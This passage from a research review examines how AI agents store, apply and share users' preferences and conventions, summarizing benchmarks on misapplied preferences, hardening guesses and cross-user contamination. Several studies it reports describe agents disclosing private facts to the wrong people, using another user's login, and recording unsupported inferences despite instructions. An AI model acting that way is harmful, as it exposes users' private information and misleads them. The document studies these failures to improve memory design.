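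Suspension suits a convention that is right in general but doesn't apply at the moment. "The wrench" was suspended while the builders took the piece for a leg. The broken leg in STALE also calls for suspension, since the user will probably cycle again in a few months. CUPMEM can mark the cycling memory as stale, but it has no label for a memory that should become active again later. STALE wouldn't reveal this problem, because each of its questions is dated to a time when the new situation still applies. A benchmark could test for it by asking about the commute again a year later.

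Deleting an entry is appropriate when it was never right or when the user wants it gone. Deletion is a poor way to handle ordinary change, because the agent can then no longer interpret old messages that use the name, or return to it if the change proves temporary. Deleting the note may also not be enough, because an agent that can still search the original conversation may find the analyst's remark about "the clean file" and save the same meaning again. To prevent this, the system has to delete the conversation as well, or keep a record that the meaning is no longer valid. If the user has asked the agent to forget the name, that record must not contain what she wanted removed.

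## When does an agent credit a user with a preference the user does not hold?

Unlike a stale memory, a misattributed preference was never right for the situation in which the agent applies it. The table shows four ways an agent could misattribute a preference to the analyst.

| Error | What happened | What the agent stored | What goes wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off request becomes a standing wish | She asked for a one-page report because her manager had five minutes to read it | "Prefers one-page reports" | The agent cuts tables that the auditors need |
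| Someone else's wish becomes hers | She pasted in an email in which a colleague complained about pie charts | "Dislikes pie charts" | The agent removes the pie charts from her slides |
| The agent's suggestion becomes her choice | The agent proposed rounding to the nearest thousand, and she wrote "fine" | "Wants figures rounded to thousands" | Small regions appear as zero |
| A real preference turns up in the wrong place | She enjoys jokes while they work | "Enjoys jokes" | The agent opens a letter to the tax office with one |

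The notes about report length, pie charts and rounding were wrong when they were written, and better retrieval would only make the agent act on them more reliably. The note about jokes is correct. Deleting it would take away something she likes, so the agent has to recognize when not to use it.

An agent can also attribute one person's preference to another when they share an account. If the analyst's son uses her assistant at home to plan a dinosaur-themed birthday party, the assistant may record that she loves dinosaurs.

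Strict rules about what to store would prevent some of these errors. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember their work with users, counts a single piece of feedback as an event, and counts something as a standing instruction only if the user explicitly told the agent always or never to do it. Its rules also exclude the assistant's speculation and anything a question merely assumes, so an agent that is asked "is my shoe broken?" must not record that the shoe is broken.

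### Who said it, and who heard it

People also lose track of who said what. In psychology, source memory is memory for where information came from, and destination memory is memory for whom one has told it to. *Can sleep affect destination memory?* describes both as parts of episodic memory, since each depends on recalling the context of an exchange. Storing the colleague's complaint about pie charts as the analyst's own is like a source error. The agent would make a destination error if it proposed the rounding to a colleague, wrongly remembered proposing it to the analyst, and took her silence for agreement.

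Nigel Gopie and Colin MacLeod (2009) studied destination memory by having people tell facts to faces and testing whether they remembered which face had received which fact. People seem to forget whom they told because they have too little attention left to link the fact to the person, according to *The influence of information generation on destination memory*. Participants remembered better when they said the person's name before telling the fact, or when the face had a distinctive feature, such as a scar. *Remembering to whom we transmit information during pandemics* reports that familiarity also helps. In a comparison that included younger and older adults, destination memory was better for celebrities' faces than for strangers'.

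*Destination memory* (El Haj, 2023) suggests that people also link what they said to a stereotype of the recipient. The stereotype presumably helps when it fits the recipient and misleads otherwise.

Keeping track of who said what should be easier for software, as long as its notes keep the transcript's record of who wrote each line. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on generated group conversations in which speakers had their own personas and adapted their vocabulary to their audience. Each question came from a particular member of the group, so the right answer could depend on who was asking.

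The best system averaged 46.0%. It scored 37.7% on questions about ambiguous terms, the closest to a name like "the clean file", and 27.1% on questions about updated information. A basic keyword search matched or beat most of the memory systems. Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems discard structure and wording that group memory depends on. The scores don't measure how often systems credit the wrong person, because the questions also test other skills, such as reasoning about time, and the researchers searched for especially hard ones.

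*SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) proposes keeping the original messages alongside separate records for each person and for the group. An agent with these records could check whether the analyst wrote the complaint about pie charts or only forwarded it.

### Can models hold a preference back?

BenchPreS, a benchmark published by Yoon and colleagues in March 2026, measures how often models apply a user's stored preferences in situations they don't suit. Models wrote messages for 10 invented users in 39 formal situations, such as explaining a rental history to a tenant screening company. Each user had five stored preferences, which covered the role the model should play, its style and tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname. Three annotators judged which preferences suited each situation, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences were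 suitable.

The benchmark measures the percentage of suitable preferences that the model applied (the appropriate application rate) and the percentage of unsuitable ones that it applied (the misapplication rate). The researchers also instructed the four largest models to include preferences that suited the task and suppress those that didn't.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied after the instruction |
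|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 74% | |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 86% | 60% | |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 83% | 85% | |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 68% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 58% | |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% | |

In one message, a model compared a user's empty rental history to a salad bar at a donut convention. In another, it signed a letter to an insurance agent "Rambo".

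Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences better also overapply them more, but their figures support this only weakly. Across the ten models, the correlation between the rates of applying suitable preferences and misapplying unsuitable ones is about 0.5. It falls below 0.1 without Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences of either kind. The four largest models were almost equally good at applying suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%.

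Comparisons within a single model give better evidence for the link between using suitable preferences and misapplying others. In both model families tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, turning reasoning on raised both rates. But the instruction to be selective cut Gemini's misapplication rate by 74 percentage points and its use of suitable preferences by only 4, so a model can follow preferences well without applying them everywhere.

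The benchmark probably makes the decision look easier than it usually is, because it excludes cases on which people might disagree. A comedian's persona is clearly wrong for a rental history, but it is harder to judge whether the analyst's preference for short reports extends to a report for the auditors.

An agent can also bring up a true fact about the user where it doesn't belong. In an example from *PersistBench* (2026), a user asks for an email requesting a short deadline extension, and the assistant tells the user's manager about the user's high blood pressure.

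### Ignoring a preference or letting it decide

An agent can also give a relevant preference too much weight. RPEval, which Feng, Gan and colleagues published in January 2026, distinguishes three ways to treat a stored preference: ignore it, let it support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate. Suppose the analyst likes bar charts. The agent should ignore this when she asks for the Leeds total. If she asks how to present the totals, it could suggest a bar chart among other options. If she asks for a chart in her favorite style, the preference should dominate.

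The benchmark's main error types are mismatches between these categories. In a "filter bubble", the assistant offers only suggestions that fit the preference when broader ones would also be useful. With "redundant information", it gives both kinds when the user wants only one. In "under-personalization", it ignores a preference that matters. Impractical suggestions, such as rhythmic music for falling asleep, and needless repetition of the user's preferences also count as errors.

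GPT-4.1 generated the requests and preferences, and people checked the 953 cases in the final test set. The models had to choose the right way to handle one preference at a time, and were reminded to judge whether it applied.

| | Correct when the preference should be ignored | Correct when it should support | Correct when it should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
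| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

When given several preferences at once, people classified all of them correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% for the models. Feng, Gan and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their results don't show this trend. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, did worst of all. They also tested only four models, which is too few to establish a trend.

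Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model infer what the user wants from how she phrased the request:

1. The model lists several possible intentions, each of which uses the stored preferences differently.
2. For each intention, it imagines how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with what she wrote.
3. Separately, it ranks how plausible each intention is, given her preferences.
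4. It adds the two ranks and chooses the intention with the lowest total.

This approximates Bayes' rule:

P(intention | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory).

A user who wanted rhythmic music would probably ask for something with a good beat. A request for audio to fall asleep to is therefore evidence that the user doesn't want rhythmic music, even if the agent's memory of that user is full of dance tracks.

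On RPEval, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 24% of cases with several preferences, compared with 7% for the best of the simpler prompts. It also succeeded in 73% of cases that had gone wrong in a large commercial assistant, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. A prompt that only reminded the model to check whether each preference applied succeeded in 13%. Such reminders are therefore unreliable, even though the instruction in BenchPreS worked well.

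### Remembering a preference without acting on it

An agent that becomes too cautious will fail to use preferences that matter. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems in July 2026 on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. Their "preferences" include facts such as allergies. For each preference, the Know test was a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. The Act test was a task that did not mention the preference but should take it into account, such as planning a spring picnic. A system passed the Act test if its answer took better account of the preference than an answer from the same model without memory.

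Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, acting on about two-thirds of the preferences it had recalled. GPT-4o mini acted on 16% when it read the conversations directly and 55% when it used Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations. Systems used health and therapy-related information least, although ignoring it can do the most harm.

The researchers examined 722 cases in which Mem0 had stored a preference but the model did not act on it. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 31% of the cases, so in those Mem0 had failed to retrieve the right information for the task. Stating the preference outright fixed another 53%, in which the model had apparently not recognized the preference in the conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model did not follow the preference even when it was stated outright.

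The Act test gives no credit for holding a preference back, so a system that applied everything it knew could do very well on it. A system that ignored every preference would have a misapplication rate of zero in BenchPreS. Developers who optimize for only one of these scores may increase the failures that the other measures.

### How a guess hardens into a profile

A wrong guess can become more firmly established each time the agent uses it. Suppose the analyst asks for gift ideas for a seven-year-old, and the agent infers that she has a child. Weeks later, it suggests a meeting time "that avoids the school run". She accepts the time and ignores the remark, because she is thinking about the meeting. If the agent takes her reply as confirmation, its next summary may describe her as a parent.

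Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied this loop with 300 simulated users, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. The users' 24 attributes, such as age, income and household size, came from US census records. After each conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to memory. The assistant could read the earlier summaries while talking to the user in some runs but not in others.

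When the assistant had memory, 38% of its replies repeated or assumed something about the user that came only from an earlier session. Most of this information was correct, and only 3% of replies carried forward a wrong value. The table shows what happened to those wrong values when users spoke freely and when they tried not to state their attributes.

| What happened to a wrong value | Users spoke freely | Users avoided stating attributes |
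|---|---|---|
| The user corrected it | 31% | 3% |
| The system recorded it again without a correction | 45% | 68% |
| The model inferred it again at the next check | 33% | 52% |

The system recorded these values even though its instructions were to write down only what the user had said.

To test whether mentioning an attribute leads to further mentions and disclosures, Kaneko and colleagues removed all mentions of some attributes from the assistant's replies for ten sessions. New disclosures fell by 2.3 times as much as they would have if each mention affected only the user's next message. A mention therefore seems to make later mentions more likely, and these prompt the user to disclose more.

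The users' silence is normal. David Lewis wrote in 1979 about how listeners let a speaker's presuppositions pass. Objecting to "the school run" would interrupt a conversation about something else. In a pilot with eight people, participants left 80% of the assistant's mentions uncorrected and corrected 5% when memory was on. But the researchers had asked them not to state the attributes and didn't record the participants' actual attributes, so the pilot doesn't show whether wrong guesses persisted.

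The study measured personal facts, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences. The loop could be harder to escape with preferences, because the analyst knows whether she has a child but may have no settled view on rounding. If the agent always rounds to thousands, she may never see the version she would have preferred.

An agent's notes can also overstate how certain the user was. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that a summarizer can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite experiments by Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, in which agents sometimes stored a user's claim in more confident words than the user had used. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claims less.

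Kaneko and colleagues weakened the loop by telling the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about the user's attributes unless the user brought them up. The share of replies with such mentions fell from 54% to 12%. Helpfulness did not drop, and continuity with earlier sessions fell only from 4.5 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. But the instruction still let the assistant draw on the user's past preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how to stop the loop for preferences. Unlike a child, whom the agent can leave unmentioned when it plans a meeting, a supposed preference for rounded figures shows in the reply whenever the agent acts on it.

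### Is it worth guessing at all?

Users rarely state their preferences. This is the main objection to having an agent avoid wrong guesses by storing only what users say outright. Feng, Ma and Chersoni cite a large analysis of ChatGPT use in which most people treated it as a tool for jobs such as editing emails, translating and fixing code. In their example, a user reveals a peanut allergy only in an email that the assistant is polishing. An agent that waited for a direct statement might later recommend pad thai with crushed peanuts. Current assistants do infer some of what they store. Dash and colleagues (2026) distinguish memories that users ask ChatGPT to keep from those it infers.

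Models infer too much about users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six writing tasks. Another model checked every claim about the person. The researchers accepted claims that restated the facts or followed from them in one common-sense step. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims went further, relying on a stereotype or making something up.

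These percentages count every claim that the facts did not support, even if it happened to be true of the invented person. They also depend on the tasks, some of which practically require invention. When models described the person's apartment, 58% of their claims went beyond the evidence, compared with 27% when they chose a birthday gift.

When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong. The models could apparently judge what the evidence supported, but often didn't while writing. This is a reason to infer preferences in a separate step and not to count anything the agent invents for a letter or a profile as evidence. Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence.

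Without such labels, guesses can accumulate. In a small pilot with two invented users, GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125 over eight rounds. It still included the inference that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The growth is unsurprising because the prompt had told the models to keep earlier attributes, but no model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction.

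Most of this evidence comes from invented users. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) point out in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that the same is true of most personalization research, and that it is unclear how well personalized systems work for real people.

### From one request to a rule

If the analyst asks the agent to remove duplicates from a table, she may not want this done with every table. How strongly the request suggests a general preference depends on how likely she would have been to make it without one. If she is counting customers, almost anyone would ask for the same thing, so the request is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the task gives no reason to remove duplicates.

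An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the agent starts with a 20% chance that the user has a standing wish to have duplicates removed. If she does, she will ask for it 90% of the time. If she doesn't, she will ask 80% of the time when the task requires it and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If the occasions are independent, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| What the agent has observed | Chance that she has a standing wish |
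|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One request, in a task that requires it | 22% |
| Two requests, both in tasks that require it | 24% |
| One request, in a task that doesn't require it | 69% |
| Two requests, in separate tasks that don't require it | 95% |
| One request in a task that doesn't require it, then a similar task in which she leaves the duplicates in | 20% |

Repeated requests are weak evidence of a preference when the task explains them all. Five requests during one project may have a single cause, such as a faulty export, and should count for little more than one. The agent also has to notice when the user could have made the request but didn't, and it will miss this evidence if it stores only requests.

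The user's wording can make much of this counting unnecessary. "Always remove duplicates" states a rule, although the agent may still have to work out whether "always" means in this project or everywhere. If she changes something the agent did by default, that is fairly strong evidence of a preference, because the change took her some effort. Replying "fine" to the agent's suggestion is much weaker evidence, since she might have said the same to several other suggestions.

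Once the agent starts removing duplicates automatically, it loses its best evidence of whether the user wants this done. If she does, she no longer needs to ask, and if she doesn't, she may not notice. She is likely to say nothing either way, so the agent shouldn't count each table she accepts as further support for the rule. Leaving those tables out would keep the loop that Kaneko and colleagues found from turning one early guess into hundreds of apparent confirmations.

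The evidence an agent needs also depends on how serious a mistake would be. The agent can try a shorter answer after one or two hints, because she can easily ask for more detail. It needs much stronger evidence before it deletes rows that may be separate purchases.

Even strong evidence of a preference applies only to situations like those it came from. The analyst might laugh at fifty jokes while working with the agent, but her laughter isn't evidence that she wants a joke in a letter to the tax office.

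## How do one user's conventions reach other users?

The analyst's taste for jokes could also affect a letter the agent writes for someone else. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude guard against this by tying each stored memory to one account, and no other account can read it. But some organizations run a single agent for a whole team, so that people can benefit from what it has learned with their colleagues. The agent may then apply one person's conventions to another person's work.

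### Four routes

Conventions spread most simply through a single store, where the agent saves notes from all users and treats them as general knowledge. If the agent saves "Clean file: `sales_v2.csv`" without recording that "clean file" is the analyst's name for the table, it has no reason to interpret a colleague's request for the "clean file" differently.

Conventions can also spread through pooled retrieval, in which each note has an owner but one search can reach everyone's notes. Mem0, for example, keeps all users' memories in the same database, so every search has to apply the right filter, such as a user ID, to separate them. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that another memory system, AgentMemory, failed a test of whether it kept users apart. According to a later bug report, one of AgentMemory's shared search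 functions left out a filter. Without filters, a search returns the most similar notes, regardless of who owns them. In an example from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a customer support agent retrieves billing notes intended only for the finance department's agents.

In a group channel, the agent doesn't need to search for the analyst's remarks, because they are already in its context window when a colleague makes a request. A term she used with one colleague may therefore be in the window when the agent answers someone who uses it differently.

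Finally, an agent can save code or a list of steps that worked and reuse it for the next similar request. The user's convention becomes part of the saved procedure, and the agent may never mention it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that serves a research group and saves one scientist's preferred crystallography methods in a shared "playbook". When someone else asks what the group is working on, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished work.

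That playbook could also cause a different kind of harm. If the agent used the scientist's settings for a colleague's experiment that needed others, the colleague would get a wrong result, whether or not the settings revealed anything private. An agent can also disclose something about one user in an answer that is correct for another. Reducing one harm can make the other worse. For example, removing the analyst's name from a note protects her privacy but also removes the sign that the note applies only to her.

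### What "last year" means

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one user's conventions lead to wrong results for another. In its example, three people ask the same agent to count last year's patients. The first person means the calendar year, and the agent correctly answers 0. The second specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months and correctly gets 2. The agent saves this exchange. The third person asks the same question as the first, without defining "last year", and gets 2 instead of 0.

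The third person cannot know that the answer depends on a stranger's definition. In the pooling models' terms, the agent has treated one person's usage as everyone's.

To test for this, the researchers ran each task with and without the earlier user's exchange in the shared memory. They used only tasks that the agent got right without that exchange, and ran each combination three times. They counted a run as contaminated if the exchange changed the outcome.

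They wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the first user but would cause an error for the next, and sorted them into three types:

- Semantic contamination changes what a term means. One user wanted microbiology cultures to count as lab tests, and the agent then included them in another user's list of the five most frequent lab tests.
- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted a count of hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and the next user got "nonzero" when the answer was 1.
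- Procedural contamination changes how the agent goes about a task. One user wanted each medical procedure counted once per patient, and the agent then ranked procedures that way for someone who wanted the total number.

Twenty-five of the conventions were for EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital databases by writing code. It saves each question with the code that answered it and some background knowledge, then uses similar past entries as examples when it answers new questions. The other nine were for an assistant that could see every user's past messages in a simulated Slack workspace. Both agents ran on GPT-4o.

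Contamination occurred in 60% of runs with MIMIC-III and 71% with eICU, both hospital databases, and in 57% of runs in Slack. In one Slack case, an early exchange reserved #general for official announcements. When another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, the agent chose #random instead of #general, which halved the survey's reach.

Many of these errors would be hard to notice. With eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and in the rest the agent gave no answer. With MIMIC-III, whose more complicated structure made altered code more likely to break, 59% were wrong answers. Contamination therefore produced a wrong answer in about 69% of all eICU runs and 35% of MIMIC-III runs. Yang and colleagues call these failures silent, which is true of a wrong patient count but less so of an answer of "nonzero", since a user who asked for a number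 would see that something was wrong.

These rates show how often a convention misleads an agent that has retrieved it, not how often contamination happens in real teams. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors and paired them with closely related tasks. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, and the agent retrieved four of them for each question, so the misleading one was almost certain to be among them. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model might treat "past 12 months" as one person's clarification.

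### Cleaning entries before the agent saves them

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which GPT-4o rewrites each exchange before it goes into the shared memory. The rewrite is meant to keep the task, the facts and the steps of the solution, and to remove personal definitions, formatting requests and working habits. If GPT-4o can't separate the two, it saves nothing from that exchange. The table shows the percentage of contaminated runs before and after this cleaning.

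| Type of contamination | Slack | eICU | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83 → 0 | 89 → 63 | 59 → 28 |
| Transformation | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 69 → 47 |
| Procedural | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 44 → 41 |
| All | 57 → 6 | 71 → 33 | 60 → 41 |

Each figure for a single type comes from only three to seven conventions, so small differences mean little. But cleaning clearly worked much better in Slack, where the shared memory consisted only of messages. Once the rewriting had removed a convention from the text, nothing else in memory contained it.

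In the hospital databases, the convention was often in the saved code as well. One user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between the first and last measurements, and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code instead subtracted the lowest of all the measurements from the highest, perhaps because the result is never negative. Cleaning removed the user's remark about wanting only the size from the question but left the code unchanged. When another user asked for the ordinary change, the agent adapted the saved code and answered 26 instead of the correct −1.

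How much of a convention survives cleaning depends partly on how often the agent copies old code. More than half of the MIMIC-III questions require combining at least three of the database's 17 tables. Writing new code for such questions is hard, so the agent relied more on saved examples. This may explain why cleaning removed almost all transformation contamination with eICU but only about a third with MIMIC-III, although the conventions were similar.

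Some types of convention are harder to remove from reused code than others. A rounding rule may be a single function call, and a definition of "recent" may be one condition in a database query. A program could in principle find and remove either. A procedural convention can affect the order of the steps and how the code combines the tables, so there is no single line to delete. Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write new code from a cleaned description of the task. That would avoid inherited conventions but lose some of the time that reusing code saves.

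Cleaning has a drawback for the first user too. The person who defined "last year" as the past 12 months would have to repeat that next time, unless the agent also kept the definition in that person's own memory. The researchers don't report how much useful information the cleaning removed.

### What the agent reveals about the first user

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures how often shared systems disclose information they should withhold. Its benchmark has 265 invented workplace scenarios, such as assigning work or deciding whether a hospital can discharge a patient. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for who may know it. For example, human resources may know about an employee's medical appointment, but a colleague scheduling a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11.

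The researchers used two labels to distinguish two kinds of violation. An agent commits an appropriateness violation when it passes on a fact that the task doesn't call for, and a visibility violation when any fact reaches someone who shouldn't have it. The table gives averages for eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. All eight had strict instructions to protect privacy, and none had persistent memory.

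| System | Inappropriate facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 37% | 100%, by definition | 72% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26% | 15% | 49% |
| One agent per user, in direct contact | 19% | 16% | 53% |

The violation rate in the first row is 100% by definition, because all users deal with an agent that knows everything. The other rates are somewhat inflated because a fact counted as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs. Giving each user their own agent reduced leaks, but mostly because the agents shared less of everything, and they completed fewer tasks. Every task could be completed without revealing anything inappropriate, so the models could have done better on both measures.

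The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents a private memory for each user and a shared one all the agents could read. The share of needed facts that the agents found rose by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on how strict the privacy instructions were. The agents also passed on fewer inappropriate facts in messages, partly because they sent fewer messages. But visibility violations rose from 15–28% to 36–50% because the agents put restricted facts in the shared memory. Gupta and colleagues conclude that memory moved the leaks rather than stopping them. They count a fact as exposed once it is in a memory the wrong user's agent can read, even if that agent never uses it.

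Information was much more likely to leak when it seemed relevant to the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the single agent for everyone, it passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 36% of the private details attached to facts needed for the task and 43% of the facts that seemed relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision.

Conventions often involve private details. Suppose an analyst's "clean file" leaves out one branch because the company is investigating a theft there. A colleague who uses the file needs to know that the branch is missing, but may not be allowed to know why. If the agent's note about the convention includes the reason, the agent can better judge when the convention applies, but it could also leak the reason.

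The scenarios are simpler than real workplaces, where it is often less clear who may know what. Even in these scenarios, human annotators agreed only 81% of the time with the benchmark's labels for who may know a fact.

### Keeping each user's entries apart

Better judgment by the model isn't the only way to prevent leaks. Lin and colleagues summarize *MemLeak* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2026), a study with synthetic users that traced disclosure to pooled retrieval. The system searched everyone's entries together and returned some that belonged to another user. Any one of three measures blocked this route:

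- The system keeps each user's entries in a separate part of the store.
- It searches only entries whose recorded owner is the current user.
- It checks the owner of everything the search returns before the model reads it.

A filter protects users only if every search applies it, and AgentMemory shows how easily a developer can leave it out of one. A separate store for each user doesn't depend on a filter, and a final check can catch earlier mistakes. All three still need the system to record the right owner for each entry. They are also harder to apply to a summary that draws on several users' entries, because it has no single owner. Lin and colleagues recommend checking all the entries behind such a summary before releasing it.

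Blocking retrieval also prevents wrong results, since a definition that never reaches the context window can't mislead the model. But it doesn't help in a group conversation, where everyone's messages are already in context, or with code that the team has deliberately shared.

A system could also pass every test of disclosure by sharing nothing, so *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests usefulness and access control together, along with whether an agent can forget information on request. The benchmark covers shared assistants in hospitals, workplaces, campuses and households.

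### Writing the owner's name in the note

If another user's entry does reach the model, the entry's wording can affect what happens next. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Credential Is It?* using login details, which clearly belong to one person. In a simulated set of apps, they replaced the current user's login for one app with someone else's and recorded whose account the agent used.

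Adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes ("Earlier session for..., logged into Gmail") reduced use of the wrong account from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. For some models, the form of the label made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 used the wrong account in 31 of 35 runs with no name in the record, 28 with the name in brackets at the end, and 3 with the name at the start. The two labels also differed in format, so position may not explain the whole gap. Grok 4.7 used the wrong account in 28 runs with no name and in none with the name at the end. A general instruction to use only the current user's logins was less effective, reducing Sonnet's wrong-account runs from 31 to 25.

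Labels can also mislead the agent. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, Sonnet used the other person's login in 19 to 30 of 35 runs, depending on the format. So and colleagues conclude that the name should come from the authenticated session, not from the model's guess. Even when the memory was correct, agents completed three to five fewer tasks per model with the labeled notes. Labels also leave another user's login in the context window, and in the tests only separating the store by user kept it out.

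The researchers deliberately made misuse likely. When the user's own login was also in memory, Sonnet never used the other person's, and another model used it only once in 35 runs. Conventions may often lack this protection. A colleague who has never told the agent what "last year" means has no competing definition in memory, so the analyst's may be the only one the agent finds. If the note began "For the analyst, 'last year' means...", the agent would at least see that it doesn't know the colleague's definition. Nobody has tested whether such labels work as well for conventions as they do for logins, or whether they help when the convention is inside saved code.

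### What users gain from sharing

Separating users completely would prevent most of these problems, but each user would then have to teach the agent the same things. It can also lead to a lower success rate than sharing, as the test of MIXUA, the four-layer system by Wang and colleagues, shows. On tasks that only other users had attempted, using other agents, a memory private to each pair of user and agent raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points over no memory, while the best version of MIXUA raised it by 13.9. On tasks that nobody had attempted, MIXUA gained 10.1 points, compared with 5.5 for a single store.

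Before writing anything to memory, MIXUA splits each session's record into a reusable part to share and a protected part, and gives them to two separate writers. This keeps protected information in its owner's layers without relying on a model to label its own notes correctly. At most 0.02% of the researchers' checks found a planted private fact in a layer where it didn't belong. Preferences got through more often, with 0.9% to 4.8% of checks, depending on the version, finding one user's preference in memory that another user could read. This may be because a preference, such as a date format, can look like a general lesson about the task.

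ShareMem, a system by Hu and colleagues, shares procedures but not preferences. Its agent first saves a procedure in the user's own store, with blanks in place of personal values. Only changes that the agent accepts there can go on to the shared store. Blanks could also help with saved code. For example, EHRAgent could save its code for counting patients with a blank for the date range, then fill it in according to what the current user means by "last year". Blanks suit definitions and rounding rules better than procedural conventions, which may affect the whole program.

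Hu and colleagues also tested agents that could see other users' preferences as well as their procedures. They labeled each preference with its source, told the agents to treat these preferences only as hints, and reserved space for the current user's own preferences. The table shows scores out of 100 on a coding test in which each user has their own rules.

| Model | Own preferences only | Shared procedures and everyone's preferences | Shared procedures and own preferences (ShareMem) |
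|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 59.8 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 56.9 | 50.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |

Other users' preferences lowered the score by 1.3 to 7.6 points compared with ShareMem. With three of the four models, the agents did worse than agents with no shared procedures, although the difference was tiny for DeepSeek. In a second test, on services such as food delivery and travel, the loss was 0.2 to 3.2 points. Labels may therefore work less well for preferences than for logins. An agent can use only one login at a time, but another user's naming rule might influence its code even if the agent knows whose rule it is.

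The gains in these studies are compatible with the contamination that Yang and colleagues found. Much of what agents learn in MIXUA's tests, such as how to work around a software bug, applies to every user. But Yang and colleagues chose conventions that were wrong for the next user. A real team's memory will contain both kinds of information, in proportions that none of these studies measured.

Whether to reuse a convention also depends on how long a mistake would take to fix. Suppose reusing the analyst's convention saves a colleague five minutes if it fits. If the colleague would notice a poor fit at once and correct it in five minutes, reuse saves time on average when the chance of a fit is above 50%. If the error would go unnoticed and later take two hours to sort out, the chance has to be above 96%. In the earlier example of "clean" and "final", one analyst's usage gave a two-in-three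 chance that the next would use the same word, and it would take 23 analysts who all agreed to reach 96%. On these numbers, the agent could try the analyst's report layout on a colleague after a single example, but it shouldn't reuse her definition of "last year" on so little evidence.

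## What should an agent record, when should it ask, and what should the user control?

To weigh a convention in this way, an agent needs to know where it came from, who it applies to and how often it has worked. The bare note "Clean file: `sales_v2.csv`" leaves all of this out. A fuller record on the Tuesday after the analyst coined the name might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Failure it guards against |
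|---|---|---|
| Term | "the clean file" (her exact words) | The agent turns the name into a general liking for clean data |
| Meaning | `sales_v2.csv`, the March sales table without duplicate rows | The agent opens another file that someone might call clean |
| Introduced by | The analyst, on Monday, after the agent removed the duplicates | The agent treats its own suggestion or a colleague's phrase as hers |
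| Accepted by | The agent, which named the file in its reply | The agent uses the name with someone who has never heard it |
| Scope | The analyst's work on March sales, until new data arrive | The agent applies the name to another user or project |
| Times used with success | 1 (she checked the totals) | The agent takes silence as proof that the name worked |
| Last confirmed | Tuesday | The agent relies on a meaning that has since changed |
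| Status | Active | Memory holds an old and a new meaning, and the agent can't tell which is current |

The meaning includes both a description and a path, because either one alone can fail to identify the right file. If the analyst renames the file, the agent can still find it by its description. If someone saves a different table under the old name, the agent can notice that the path and the description no longer match.

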